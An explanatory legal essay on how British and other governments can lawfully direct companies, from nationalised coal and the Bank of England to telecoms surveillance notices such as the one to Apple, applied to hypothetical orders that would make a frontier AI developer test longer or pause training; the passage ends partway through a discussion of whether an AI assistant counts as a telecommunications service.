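# Government powers to direct AI developers, whether private, designated or state-owned

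## What a government direction to a company is

A government direction is a binding instruction that a minister or other public authority gives to a named body or company under a legal power. Directions have a long history in essential industries such as fuel, post and telephones. In 1976, for example, a British minister told Parliament that the Energy Act of that year let the government direct how undertakings produced, supplied and used fuel in an emergency, and what stocks of petroleum they held (Hansard, 1976).

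A frontier AI developer is a company or public body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and only a handful exist. A government might want one of them to test a model for longer or keep it off the market. Whether a minister could lawfully order this depends on the country, the statute, and whether the developer is an ordinary private company, a private company that the government has singled out for special duties, or a state-owned company.

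### Why a minister needs authority in law

A minister needs legal authority beyond holding office to command a company. Baroness Scotland, answering for the British government in Hansard (2003), said that "Ministers can act only within the law" and that the government needs legislation to impose a legal obligation on somebody.

The reason is that ministers get their powers from three sources, which the House of Lords Constitution Committee lists in *The pre-emption of Parliament*: Acts of Parliament, the royal prerogative (the remaining powers that the Crown holds without any Act) and the common law, which judges have built up case by case. The common law lets a minister do many of the things that a private person can do, such as sign a contract or employ staff. In one case the committee discussed, a health secretary kept a list of people unsuitable to work with children, without a statute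 authorising it. The Court of Appeal found the list lawful because a private person could have kept one too and the list by itself did not interfere with anyone's rights.

A private person cannot order a stranger's company to stop work, and in practice a minister cannot either without an Act that confers the power. The US Supreme Court held President Truman to a similar limit in 1952, in the Youngstown case, when it struck down his seizure of the country's steel mills.

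### Five other ways to move a company

People often confuse directions with the other means governments use to get what they want. For example, a government might demand that an AI developer test its models for longer before selling them.

Parliament could turn the demand into a rule that binds every developer, including future ones, without naming any of them. A regulator could instead make the demand a condition of a licence, but this works only if the activity requires a licence. The company then complies to avoid risking its licence.

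The government could also act as a customer and put longer testing into a contract, which the company is free to decline. If the government owns shares, it can vote them and press the board. The Institute for Government's *Public bodies* describes the government's relationship with Britain's public corporations as that of a shareholder. Finally, a minister can telephone the chief executive and ask for longer testing. The company may find the request hard to refuse, particularly if it hopes for public contracts, but it has no legal duty to comply, and the call leaves little for a court to examine.

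A government can issue a direction to a company without the company's agreement and without owning shares in it. A direction can apply to a single company, and a minister can usually issue one much faster than Parliament can pass an Act. These features make directions attractive in an emergency, and they are also why the statutes that grant such powers tend to attach conditions to them.

### General and specific directions

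A general direction concerns how a body conducts its work as a whole, such as what to prioritise. A specific direction tells the body to do, or not to do, one particular thing. Ireland's *Postal and Telecommunications Services Act, 1983* provided for both kinds of direction to the country's postal and telephone companies. The minister could require either company to follow the government's "policy decisions of a general kind", or to do, or refrain from doing, anything the minister specified as necessary in the national interest.

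The distinction between general and specific directions is hard to draw in practice. Suppose a café owner tells the manager to put food safety ahead of speed. That is a general instruction, because it covers every shift and leaves the manager to work out what it means in the kitchen. "Throw away the chicken in the back fridge" is a specific one. But the owner might also say that the café must never serve meat from a fridge warmer than five degrees. This is worded as a rule for all fridges on all days, yet if the back fridge is the only warm one, it is in effect an order to throw away the chicken.

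Australian courts have considered such a rule. The Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Commission was a public body that made grants, and by statute the minister could give it only "general directions". In the 1990s a minister told the Commission to refuse money to any organisation that a Special Auditor, appointed by the minister, found unfit to receive it. A full bench of the Federal Court struck down that direction because an outsider would be deciding case by case which organisations could receive grants. In December 2002 another direction barred grants to any organisation that had one of the Commission's office-holders or certain of its staff as a director. In practice this cut off grants to a national legal aid secretariat, because the Commission's deputy chairperson was one of its directors. The secretariat sued and lost. In *National Aboriginal & Torres Strait Islander Legal Services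 Secretariat Limited v Minister* (2003), the Federal Court held that the direction was general because it set one objective standard for all applicants, even though it decided some applications in advance.

On that reasoning, a minister who may give only general directions could tell a developer to train no model above a certain size, knowing that the developer had exactly one such model. But the judge thought that a direction dictating the result of all or nearly all applications would have departed too far from the scheme of the Act. His ruling also depended on the wording of a single Australian statute, and statutes differ a good deal. When an MP asked which British energy statutes allowed specific directions, John Smith, replying for the Energy Secretary in Hansard (1975), listed some that allowed general directions and some that allowed specific ones. Others did not define the directions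 as either.

Two imagined orders make it possible to compare one country's powers with another's:

- **The general test order:** a developer must put safety testing ahead of release dates in all its work.
- **The specific test order:** a developer must stop training one named model for 90 days.

The general test order covers everything the company does, but an official would struggle to prove a breach because the company decides from day to day how much testing is enough. The specific test order is much easier to check. It also costs the developer money from the first day, so it is more likely to end up in court. A statute may well allow only one of them.

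### Designation

Designation is a formal decision that names a company, and the word has two nearly opposite uses.

In the first sense, designation brings a company under duties. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, covers medium and large firms that run other businesses' IT systems, an estimated 1,500 to 1,700 out of some 11,000. It leaves out small firms, but the authorities could still bring one under duties by designating it a critical supplier, as a committee heard in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). Designation in this sense often comes before a direction, because the statute may let the minister direct only designated companies.

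In the second use, designation shuts a company out of a market by requiring everyone else to stop dealing with it. Something close to this happened to Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, in October 2009. The British Treasury suspected the bank of a connection with Iran's nuclear programme and directed everyone in the financial sector to have no commercial dealings with it.

### What to ask of a power

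A power of direction can be much narrower in the statute than a headline suggests. Seven questions reveal most of the difference.

1. **Who can the minister direct?** The power may cover anyone, one sector, or only designated companies. A developer outside that circle can lawfully ignore the order.
2. **What must the minister find first?** Some statutes ask only that a direction seem expedient to the minister. Others require a finding that it is necessary for national security, or that a particular danger exists.
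3. **Must the minister consult the company?** An AI developer usually knows far more about its model than a ministry does, so an order without consultation is more likely to rest on a mistake.
4. **May the order stay secret?** If so, rivals, customers and most of Parliament may never learn of it.
5. **Who pays for the loss?** A developer that rents its computers may go on paying for them while a training run stands still.
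6. **What is the penalty for disobeying?** A very rich company may prefer a modest fine to a lost quarter.
7. **What can a court review?** A judge may be able to weigh the order's effects, or only to check that the minister had the power.

The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, which gives the Treasury power over banks, answers some of these questions, for example. The UK Supreme Court, in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), listed three safeguards. The Treasury had to lay a direction before Parliament, and the direction lapsed unless Parliament approved it within 28 days. The direction had to be proportionate to the risk to the national interest. Anyone affected could ask the High Court to set it aside. The Act had no provision on consultation, and this omission became one of the two issues in the case.

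### Judicial review, necessity and proportionality

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public authority acted within its legal powers and by a fair process. It is not an appeal on the merits, so a judge cannot quash a decision merely for being wrong. The Institute for Government's *Judicial review* gives three main grounds: the minister lacked the power, the process was unfair, or the decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable person could have made it. Courts rarely accept the last ground. A breach of human rights is a further ground. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that even if a company wins, the public body may be able to make the same decision again, provided that it does so lawfully.

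Necessity and proportionality let a judge look harder at the substance. Necessity asks whether the government needs this measure, or whether a milder one would do the job. Proportionality includes that question and goes on to ask whether the harm outweighs the good. In British law these tests apply mainly where human rights are at stake, or where the statute itself demands them. Lord Reed, one of the judges in the Bank Mellat case, broke the test into four steps, which the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out. Applied to the specific test order, they would run roughly as follows:

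- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the developer's rights?
- Does halting this model actually serve the aim?
- Could the minister have used something less intrusive, such as closer monitoring, without giving up too much of the aim?
- Does the damage to the developer outweigh the likely benefit?

The third step could lead a careless judge to strike down almost any law, because a judge with any imagination can nearly always think of a slightly less drastic measure. Lord Reed took this warning from the American judge Justice Blackmun.

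The court quashed the order. All the judges accepted the four steps but divided five to four on the result. The majority held that the Treasury had failed to justify singling out Bank Mellat, because other comparable banks posed the same risk. By six to three, the court also held that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond. That majority reasoned that a person whom an order specifically targets has this right unless the statute excludes it or consultation would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose.

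Both points apply to the specific test order. A British minister who halted one company's model while its rivals trained similar ones would need a reason particular to that model. The minister would also need a good reason for not consulting the company first, and real urgency might be one. Timing favours the government, though, because the Treasury made its direction in October 2009 and the Supreme Court did not rule until June 2013. A 90-day order would expire years before such a judgment, so the developer's real hope would be to persuade a judge to suspend it at the start.

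### Who the developers are, and who can reach them

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers five of the leading frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American companies or belong to one, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The other large group of developers is in China, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the best known.

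Wider counts are similar. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 30, those in South Korea five, and those in Britain, France and Canada one each. Companies alone produced 87 of the year's 95 models, and universities alone produced one. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and a company can have the state among its shareholders, so these figures are only a rough guide to who owns the frontier developers. But they leave little doubt that nearly all of these developers are private and that most are subject to the US or Chinese government.

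No other government can solve this problem by drafting a better law. The British or Dutch parliament can pass an Act that lets a minister halt the training of a dangerous model. But if the company's engineers, computers and bank accounts are in California, the minister has the legal power to give the order and no practical way to enforce it there. The government's only leverage is over whatever the company has in the country, which may be an office or just its customers.

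A government could also direct the companies that own the computers AI developers use, if the data centres are on its soil. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment under which the Secretary of State could acquire powers to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text. Such powers might stop a model from running in Britain, but they would not stop a training run abroad. The United States has 5,427 data centres by Stanford HAI's count, more than ten times as many as any other country.

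## General directions to Britain's nationalised industries

The phrase "directions of a general character" became standard in British law after the Second World War, when a Labour government nationalised coal, gas, electricity and other industries. Nationalisation is the transfer by law of a private company, or control of it, to the state, normally with compensation. Ministers needed a legal way to direct the industries once the state owned them, and the clause they chose is still in British telecoms law.

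### The Morrison model

Labour put the mines under a public corporation, which the state owns but a separate board runs, rather than inside a government department. Herbert Morrison, the minister most closely associated with the nationalisation programme, had set out the idea in a 1933 book on transport. *Political control of state-owned utilities in the UK* (Tutton, 2019) describes the theory as a division of labour in which the government decides the broad outcomes and the board is responsible for delivering them.

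In a winter fuel shortage, a minister might decide that homes should get coal before exporters do, and the board would then work out which pits to run at weekends and how to load the trains. Voters can fairly hold the minister responsible for deciding who gets coal first. But the minister probably knows little about running pits or loading trains, and managers who take orders from politicians on such matters have to start again whenever political priorities shift.

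Tutton lists the powers that the nationalisation Acts gave ministers. They appointed the board members and could veto large capital projects. They could also give the board a formal direction where the national interest required it, and would answer to Parliament for that direction.

### The coal clause, element by element

The *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* created the National Coal Board to take over Britain's mines. A single sentence in section 3(1) allowed the Minister of Fuel and Power to give the Board directions, and every part of it affects how far that power reached.

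The minister could act only "after consultation with the Board". He had to hear the Board's view first, but he did not need its agreement. Section 3(1) set no notice period and did not require either side to put anything in writing.

The directions had to be "of a general character". The Act's list of definitions does not cover this phrase, so a court would have had to distinguish general directions from specific ones. Under the next section, if a consumers' council reported a problem and the minister concluded that the Board's general arrangements for producing or selling coal were defective, he could give "such directions as he may think requisite" to put it right. Parliament evidently chose wider wording there, which makes it harder to read section 3(1) as covering an order about one pit.

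A direction had to concern the Board's "functions", which the Act defined to include both duties and powers. These covered nearly everything the Board did, from searching for coal to selling it, along with training and research. A direction governed how the Board carried out its functions, so a minister presumably could not use one to excuse the Board from a duty that Parliament had imposed, such as the duty to cover its costs "on an average of good and bad years".

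A direction had to concern "matters appearing to the Minister to affect the national interest". This test was easy to meet, because the matter only had to affect the national interest, and only in the minister's opinion. A court could have asked whether he held that opinion honestly and reasonably, but could hardly have replaced it with its own.

Finally, the Board "shall give effect to any such directions". It had no right to refuse a valid one. The minister also appointed the chairman and the other members, so members who defied a direction had reason to worry about keeping their posts.

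Section 54 required the Board's annual report to set out every direction the Board had received that year, unless the minister notified the Board that doing so would be against the national interest. Parliament received a copy of the report.

Two neighbouring provisions gave the minister steadier control than section 3(1) did, and neither depended on a formal direction. The Board had to follow lines the minister had approved when it planned major development involving substantial capital spending, and also in its training, education and research.

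### The Bank of England's wider clause

Parliament nationalised the Bank of England in the same year and gave the Treasury a much broader power to direct it. Under section 4 of the *Bank of England Act 1946*, the Treasury could give the Bank any directions it thought "necessary in the public interest", after consulting the Governor. The section did not limit these to directions "of a general character". On its face, it would have let the Treasury order a single change in interest rates or a single loan.

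People at the time expected the Treasury to use its power to direct the Bank of England sparingly. Lord Catto, the Governor, wrote to his counterpart at the US Federal Reserve that directions would cover financial policy and not the Bank's internal administration, according to *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), an article in the Georgetown Law Journal. In 1969 the Treasury held that it could properly give directions only on major policy, where no Governor could deny the government's right to decide. John Nott, a minister, cited that view when an MP asked why the Treasury needed no powers to enforce a direction, according to Hansard's *bank of england treasury directions*.

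The section did not require anyone to tell Parliament or the public about a direction to the Bank. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor who introduced the bill, said he expected most directions to be public but wanted the option of secrecy in a war or a serious international crisis.

In 1998 another Labour government wanted the Bank to set interest rates independently, but the 1946 power to direct the Bank was too broad to allow this. Section 10 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* therefore added the words "except in relation to monetary policy" to that power. Later amendments, shown in the current text of the *Bank of England Act 1946*, also excluded the Bank's supervision of individual banks and its work on certain clearing and settlement bodies. The rest of the 1946 power is still law.

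The Treasury received a narrower power over interest rates in exchange. Under section 19 of the 1998 Act, in *Part II Monetary Policy*, it may direct the Bank on monetary policy only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require this. It must put the direction before Parliament, and the direction lapses after 28 days on which Parliament sits unless both Houses approve it. Even with approval, it can last no more than three months. When MPs pressed the responsible minister for examples during the debates on the bill, she doubted that the run on the pound in September 1992 would have qualified, but thought that a war's effect on oil supplies might, according to *Executive Override of Central Banks*.

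### How often ministers gave formal directions

As far as the record shows, ministers almost never gave general directions to Britain's nationalised industries. In June 1947 an MP asked Emanuel Shinwell, the first minister to hold the power over coal, what directions he had given. Shinwell declined to say and told the MP to wait for the National Coal Board's annual report (Hansard, 1947). Geoffrey Lloyd, who later held the same office, said that he had given no general directions to the coal, electricity or gas authorities since taking office (Hansard, 1952). When an MP joked that this was a great tribute to the efficiency of the industries and of the previous minister, Lloyd replied that he would have to extend the tribute to all his predecessors, which suggests that they had given none either.

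Later answers were similar. According to Hansard (1965), the Minister of Power had given no general directions about building programmes in the past year. In Hansard's *nationalised industries*, an MP asked the industry minister Gregor Mackenzie about general directions to the chairmen of the industries his department sponsored, and he answered "None". In Hansard's *bank of england*, the Treasury gave the same answer about the Bank of England for the period since 1963. In 2011 the Chancellor, George Osborne, said that none of his predecessors had ever used the power to direct the Bank.

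Each parliamentary answer covers only some industries or years, and a minister could keep a direction to the Coal Board out of its annual report. But Tutton, looking at the whole period of nationalisation, also concludes that ministers hardly used their power to give general directions.

The few directions that turn up are routine. In Hansard (1981), an industry minister listed those given to the Post Office and the British Steel Corporation since May 1979. All of them concerned loans, reserves, statistics or the layout of accounts.

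### What ministers did instead

Ministers influenced the chairmen informally by talking to them. Tutton argues that they preferred this because it let them intervene often and avoid Parliament's scrutiny. He quotes the economists John Vickers and George Yarrow, who found in 1988 that, in a reversal of the model, "general guidance was rarely offered but specific interventions were common."

Investment is the best-documented case. The government wanted to cut public spending in 1968, and the nationalised fuel industries were large investors. The minister, Ray Gunter, said in an answer reproduced in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Ministry of Power* that the Chancellor had announced cuts for 1968–69 of £17 million in electricity, £10 million in gas and £4 million in coal, and that he had since "agreed" a further £16 million cut with the electricity industry. The industry was in a poor position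 to disagree because it needed ministerial approval for its capital spending. Ministers also used their control over finance to press boards about prices, staffing and where to buy equipment.

Pit closures show how hard it could be to tell who had made a decision. In February 1969 an MP asked the Minister of Power how many Scottish pits would close, given a recent "policy decision" on the rate of closures. The minister replied that the Coal Board expected the Scottish workforce to shrink by slightly less than the previous year's 5,800, and that closures were "a matter for the Board" (Hansard, 1969). He was legally right, because section 3(1) did not let him close a pit. The exchange does not establish whether he had influenced the overall rate, but if he had, there was no formal direction for MPs to question him about.

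Parliament's practice made this worse. Viscount Hailsham explained in Hansard that ministers would answer questions about their power to give a board a general direction, unless the direction was merely local. This rule did not cover private conversations about prices.

### Three attempts at reform

The House of Commons set up a Select Committee on Nationalised Industries in 1956, and in 1968 the committee published a long report on ministerial control. Its main criticism, which Vickers and Yarrow later repeated, was that ministers gave too little guidance on policy and interfered too much in management. The committee wanted ministers to set clear economic objectives and then leave the boards to meet them. This would work for a target such as a rate of return, but less well when a village was about to lose the pit that was its only employer, because a minister who cared about the village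 would want to discuss that particular pit. Hansard (1969) records that the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, was still promising a reply to the report in February 1969.

The National Economic Development Office (NEDO), a public body, published *A Study of UK Nationalised Industries* on 18 November 1976 (Hansard, 1977). An MP summarised it as concluding that the arm's-length relationship between government and the industries had failed (Hansard, 1976). NEDO proposed a Policy Council for each major industry, to sit between the minister and the board. According to Commercial Motor's *State transport needs re-think*, the council would have agreed the industry's objectives, endorsed its plans and monitored its results. The minister would no longer have been able to intervene directly with the board, but could have overruled the council by a specific direction in extreme circumstances. The government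 would have published every direction when it issued it.

NEDO was thus offering ministers a stronger formal power in return for giving up the informal one. The government rejected the councils, but its 1978 White Paper (a statement of planned policy) recommended that ministers be able to give the boards specific directions. An energy minister confirmed in Hansard (1978) that a companion plan for electricity included a power of "general or specific direction".

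Labour lost office in 1979 before it could carry this out. The new Conservative government decided against it, and John Biffen, a Treasury minister, explained in Hansard (1980) that the government wanted to interfere as little as possible in the industries' detailed affairs.

A new power to give specific directions might have changed less than its supporters hoped. According to Hansard (1975), ministers could already give both general and specific directions to the Post Office and the British Steel Corporation. After 1979, the directions to these two bodies concerned only matters such as loans and accounts. Ministers who can give specific directions may still prefer informal contact, such as a telephone call.

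### Does an unused power matter?

Critics can argue that a formal power makes informal pressure both stronger and harder to trace. A chairman who receives a private request knows that the minister could order him to comply if he refused, so he gives way without a formal direction. That leaves no direction to publish in the annual report, for MPs to ask about or for a court to review.

The coal industry fits this account only in part. Ministers certainly put pressure on the boards, but section 3(1) was probably not their main means of doing so, since they could not use it to direct an individual pit. Money and appointments gave them more bargaining power. Chairmen could also resist. An MP reported in Hansard (1968) that the Coal Board's chairman regarded himself as responsible to the nation as a whole, not to individual ministers who came and went. The Spectator's *more light*, from 1959,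 complained that the boards were free of any "effective Ministerial control".

The Bank of England offers better evidence that an unused power has effects. Until 1998 the Chancellor had the final say on interest rates, which *Executive Override of Central Banks* attributes to section 4. No Chancellor had to use the section 4 power, because both the Chancellor and the Bank knew that the Chancellor would prevail in a dispute.

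Defenders of the power reply that it disciplines the minister as well. A Governor who objects to a private request can invite the Chancellor to put it in a formal direction and take responsibility for it. Hewitt (2026), in *A balancing act in public ownership*, suggests that the section 4 power, as an option of last resort, may have helped to secure the Bank's operational independence. Hewitt works at the Bank and offers this only as a possibility, but an episode from the financial crisis of 2007–2008 supports it. Chancellor Alistair Darling asked whether he could direct the Bank in its role as emergency lender. His officials advised that it might be legally possible, but he held back because he thought a public row with the Governor would be disastrous.

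Publicity probably explains much of the difference between the two industries. A quarrel between the Chancellor and the Governor can unsettle financial markets within hours, so the government risks a good deal by overruling the Bank. Few people outside the industry would have noticed a minister putting pressure on the Coal Board. The defenders' reply therefore holds only if people can see when the power is used.

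A very wide power can also be a nuisance to the minister who holds it. MPs asked the Treasury to use section 4 to publish the Governors' salaries and stop Governors making controversial speeches. In 1953 one MP wanted the Bank to hurry to put the Queen's portrait on its banknotes in time for the coronation. *Executive Override of Central Banks* points out that a minister with a narrower power can tell people who make such requests that the decision is not the government's to make.

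### An imagined Frontier AI Corporation Act

Suppose Parliament nationalises a frontier AI developer as the Frontier AI Corporation, whose functions are to train, test and release AI models. The Act that creates the corporation copies section 3 of the coal Act and changes only the names.

The general test order, which puts safety testing ahead of release dates in all the Corporation's work, would probably be lawful. Testing and release are both among the Corporation's functions, the order covers all of its models, and a minister could easily conclude that the safety of powerful AI affects the national interest. The minister would have to consult the Corporation, though one meeting might be enough. If the Act also required the Corporation to cover its costs, its board might object that delays would prevent it from doing so. But a duty to break even on average over several years would allow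 a loss in some of them.

The specific test order, which stops the training of one named model for 90 days, would probably fail as a general direction. It concerns one model and one action, and the same statute would contain a wider power for other purposes, as the coal Act did. The minister could reword it as a rule limiting the size of all models, which the Australian ruling on grants might allow, but a British court would not have to follow that ruling. If the minister issued the rule a week after one large model had alarmed officials, a judge might well decide that it was really a specific direction.

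The neighbouring provisions might help the minister more. Research is most of what an AI developer does, whereas it was a minor part of a coal board's work. If the Corporation had to conduct its research on lines that the minister approved, the minister could refuse to approve a type of model, or perhaps withdraw approval later. The rule on capital spending would give the minister a say over a new data centre, but probably not over rented computers.

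Parliament could avoid the problem by choosing different words for the power of direction:

| Wording | Model for it | General test order | Specific test order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Directions of a general character" | *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* | Probably allowed | Probably not allowed |
| "Such directions" as the minister thinks necessary in the public interest | *Bank of England Act 1946* | Allowed | Allowed |
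| "General or specific" directions | The 1978 proposal for electricity | Allowed | Allowed |
| Directions only in extreme circumstances, for up to three months, with Parliament's approval | *Part II Monetary Policy* | Allowed only in an emergency, and only briefly | Allowed in an emergency |

The wording of the Bank of England Act 1946 is the simplest, but it would let a minister interfere in anything from the choice of training data to a chatbot's answers about the government. A power to give "general or specific" directions carries the same risk unless the Act limits the subjects they can cover. A safer Act would keep the coal Act's wording for ordinary policy and add a separate power to suspend the training or release of a named model for up to 90 days. The minister would first have to find that the model posed a serious danger.

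The Act would also need to require faster publication. If the Corporation had to disclose directions only in its annual report, as the Coal Board did, a 90-day order could begin and end before Parliament heard of it. If the government published each direction when it issued it, as under NEDO's rule, MPs could question the minister while the model was still on hold.

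## Secret and public directions to British telecoms companies

In 1984 Parliament turned British Telecommunications, the state telephone corporation, into a company, and the government sold just over half of its shares. Ministers gave up most of an owner's control but kept a version of the coal clause in section 94 of the Act that privatised the company. Section 94 let them give directions to private telephone companies, and for years they used it in secret to collect records of the public's communications. Parliament has since replaced it with new powers, which ministers have used on Apple and Huawei.

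### Section 94

The *Telecommunications Act 1984* repeated much of the 1946 wording. After consulting a company, the minister could give it "directions of a general character". A direction had to concern national security or relations with a foreign government, a narrower range of subjects than the coal Act's "national interest". But the minister needed only to think the direction "requisite or expedient" for one of those purposes.

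A second subsection let the minister order a company "to do, or not to do, a particular thing". Four years earlier, the same government had decided not to take such a power over the nationalised industries. Together, the two subsections let a minister tell a telephone company to keep a hostile country's equipment out of all its exchanges, or to cut off a single line.

A direction could cost private shareholders money, so the minister could pay a grant towards a company's losses if the Treasury approved. The company had to obey even if the direction conflicted with its other duties under the Act.

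The secrecy provisions went further than those for coal. The minister had to lay every direction before Parliament, unless he thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or anyone's commercial interests. He could also forbid the company to reveal a direction.

In 2003 Parliament amended the *Telecommunications Act 1984* to tighten the test for giving a direction. A direction had to be "necessary", and the minister had to believe it was proportionate. The power now covered both the regulator Ofcom and companies that ran public communications networks. The minister could direct those companies about their other businesses too. Section 94 still set no time limit on a direction and did not require a judge to approve one.

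### How ministers used it to collect data in bulk

Communications data shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wanted large amounts of it to look for unknown terrorists and spies. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, described how GCHQ got the data in *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2018).

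In November 2001, two months after the attacks on New York, GCHQ asked the Foreign Secretary for a set of general directions, which he made a week later. Each covered all communications on a company's network and required the company to supply data about them "if requested to do so by GCHQ". GCHQ then told the company which data it wanted, sometimes in a letter and sometimes only orally. Some companies may never have seen the direction.

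The directions were often much broader than necessary. In December 2009, for example, GCHQ asked for a direction covering only the two sets of data it had agreed on with a telecoms company. But the direction the Foreign Secretary made in January 2010 covered everything on the company's network.

The Foreign Secretary had been making directions about communications data since at least March 1998, but the government admitted this only on 4 November 2015, when it published a draft of a new surveillance law. By then Privacy International, a campaign group, had challenged the use of section 94 in the tribunal.

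### The Privacy International rulings

In its first judgment, in October 2016, the tribunal held that the collection of data under section 94 had breached the right to privacy until November 2015. The public could not have known that the government was using the section in this way, and outside supervision had been inadequate.

The tribunal also considered who had chosen the data. Section 94 gave the power to the minister, who could not lawfully delegate it to GCHQ. A GCHQ witness at first said that officials had a "purely formal" role and that the Foreign Secretary had always chosen the categories of data. After the tribunal asked for details and GCHQ searched its files, the witness corrected his evidence and acknowledged that GCHQ had made the choice itself in a number of cases.

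The government then changed its argument, saying that the Foreign Secretary had approved the collection of all the data and so had also approved any smaller part that GCHQ might ask for. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected this because GCHQ had not claimed in most of its requests that it needed all the data. When GCHQ gave a reason for wanting a general direction, it was flexibility. The tribunal also held that section 94 required the minister to impose both general and particular requirements personally. An Australian court had objected to something similar when a minister's general direction left an outside auditor to decide which bodies could receive grants.

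The tribunal concluded that most of the directions at issue from 2001 to 2012 were unlawful. The general directions made after the 2003 amendment delegated the minister's power, and they were disproportionate because they went further than GCHQ needed. Their wording also gave the agency "carte blanche", which human rights law does not allow.

Yet the tribunal quashed none of the directions. It found no evidence that GCHQ had ever taken data beyond what it had described to the Foreign Secretary, and by 2014 he was in practice deciding what it collected. The companies had also obeyed in good faith. The outcome was generous to the government, but the case changed how ministers worked. In October 2016, after seeing a draft of the first judgment, the Foreign Secretary replaced all his general directions with ones that specified the data, as the official who oversaw surveillance had recommended.

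The ruling on delegation would matter if a minister ordered an AI developer to run "any test that the AI Security Institute requests". The institute is the government body that tests advanced models. If the statute gives the power to the minister alone, the order could repeat the Foreign Secretary's mistake by letting the institute decide what the developer must do. The minister would have to choose the tests, or at least approve them.

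In October 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled that EU law bars member states from making companies hand over such data to their intelligence agencies in a "general and indiscriminate" way, even for national security. The ruling bound British courts because it came during the transition period after Britain left the EU. In *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021), the tribunal therefore declared section 94 incompatible with EU law. The government conceded that the section lacked clear rules on when ministers could use it, set no limit on how long a direction lasted, and provided for no binding review by a court or other independent body.

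Privacy International later decided not to pursue further remedy. After almost nine years of proceedings, the tribunal closed the case with a one-page order, *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2024).

### Two kinds of notice under the 2016 Act

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* repealed section 94 with effect from February 2019. Intelligence agencies now need a warrant to collect communications data in bulk. For other demands, the Act lets ministers issue two kinds of notice.

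A **national security notice** requires a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take specified steps that a minister considers necessary for national security. The Act's examples include helping an intelligence agency with its work and dealing with an emergency. The minister cannot use a notice to get around the need for a warrant.

A **technical capability notice** requires an operator to maintain the technical means of complying with warrants, which might include the ability to remove encryption it has applied to its customers' messages. Even with a notice in place, the police need a warrant to obtain anyone's data. Ministers can give these notices to companies abroad.

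Before giving either kind of notice, the minister must consult the company and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review and does not make the decision afresh. The company can ask the minister to review the notice, and the minister must then consult a commissioner and a board of technical experts.

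An independent person examines each notice before it takes effect, which fixes one of the faults in section 94. Parliament fixed another in 2024 by making notices lapse after two years unless the minister renews them with a commissioner's approval. But a company needs permission to reveal that it has received a notice. If it disobeys, the minister can ask a court for an injunction. The Act requires the government to contribute to operators' costs.

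### The notice to Apple

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice about iCloud, its online storage service. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that the notice covered users worldwide, including those who had turned on Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts stored files so that even Apple cannot read them. According to court documents seen by Computer Weekly, the notice required Apple to remove the protection where "reasonably practicable" and to provide access under a warrant.

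The notice soon leaked to the Washington Post. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain in February 2025 rather than build a way in. The notice angered the US government because it could have exposed Americans' data. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China".

Apple brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and the Home Office argued that even the claim's existence should stay secret. The tribunal rejected this argument in April 2025. The Home Office then issued a narrower order limited to British users, and in October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. In August 2026, Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case against the notices, announced that Apple had brought a second complaint. Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* describes this complaint as a challenge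 to a new notice covering users in Britain.

Throughout this, the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny giving Apple any notice. In February, the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, accepted that position in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The decision relied on an exemption for information about the security bodies, which does not require the government to prove that disclosure would do harm.

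The tribunal did require such proof, and the Home Office could not supply it. In *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), decided on 19 November, the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), Apple and the campaign groups had argued that public information already made this clear, so confirming it could not conceivably damage national security.

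The ruling does not cancel the notice. The tribunal will decide later how much of the notice to make public, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order* reported that Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable in Britain and that a final hearing was expected in 2027.

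Official confirmation therefore took 22 months, even though newspapers had reported the notice almost at once and Apple could afford to fight. The government has not obviously gained much, since Apple responded to the first notice by withdrawing the feature. An AI developer could likewise withdraw a chatbot from Britain and go on training the model behind it.

### Is an AI assistant a telecommunications service?

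Neither kind of notice can apply to an AI developer unless the developer is a "telecommunications operator". The 2016 Act defines this term to include much more than telephone companies. It covers anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the United Kingdom or controls a telecommunication system there.

Take a company whose AI assistant answers questions over the internet. The definition raises three points:

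- **Is a prompt a communication?** Almost certainly. The Act includes signals that pass between a person and a thing, so it does not matter that no human reads the prompt.
- **Is there a telecommunication system?** Yes, because the prompt and the answer travel over the internet. The company does not have to own the system.
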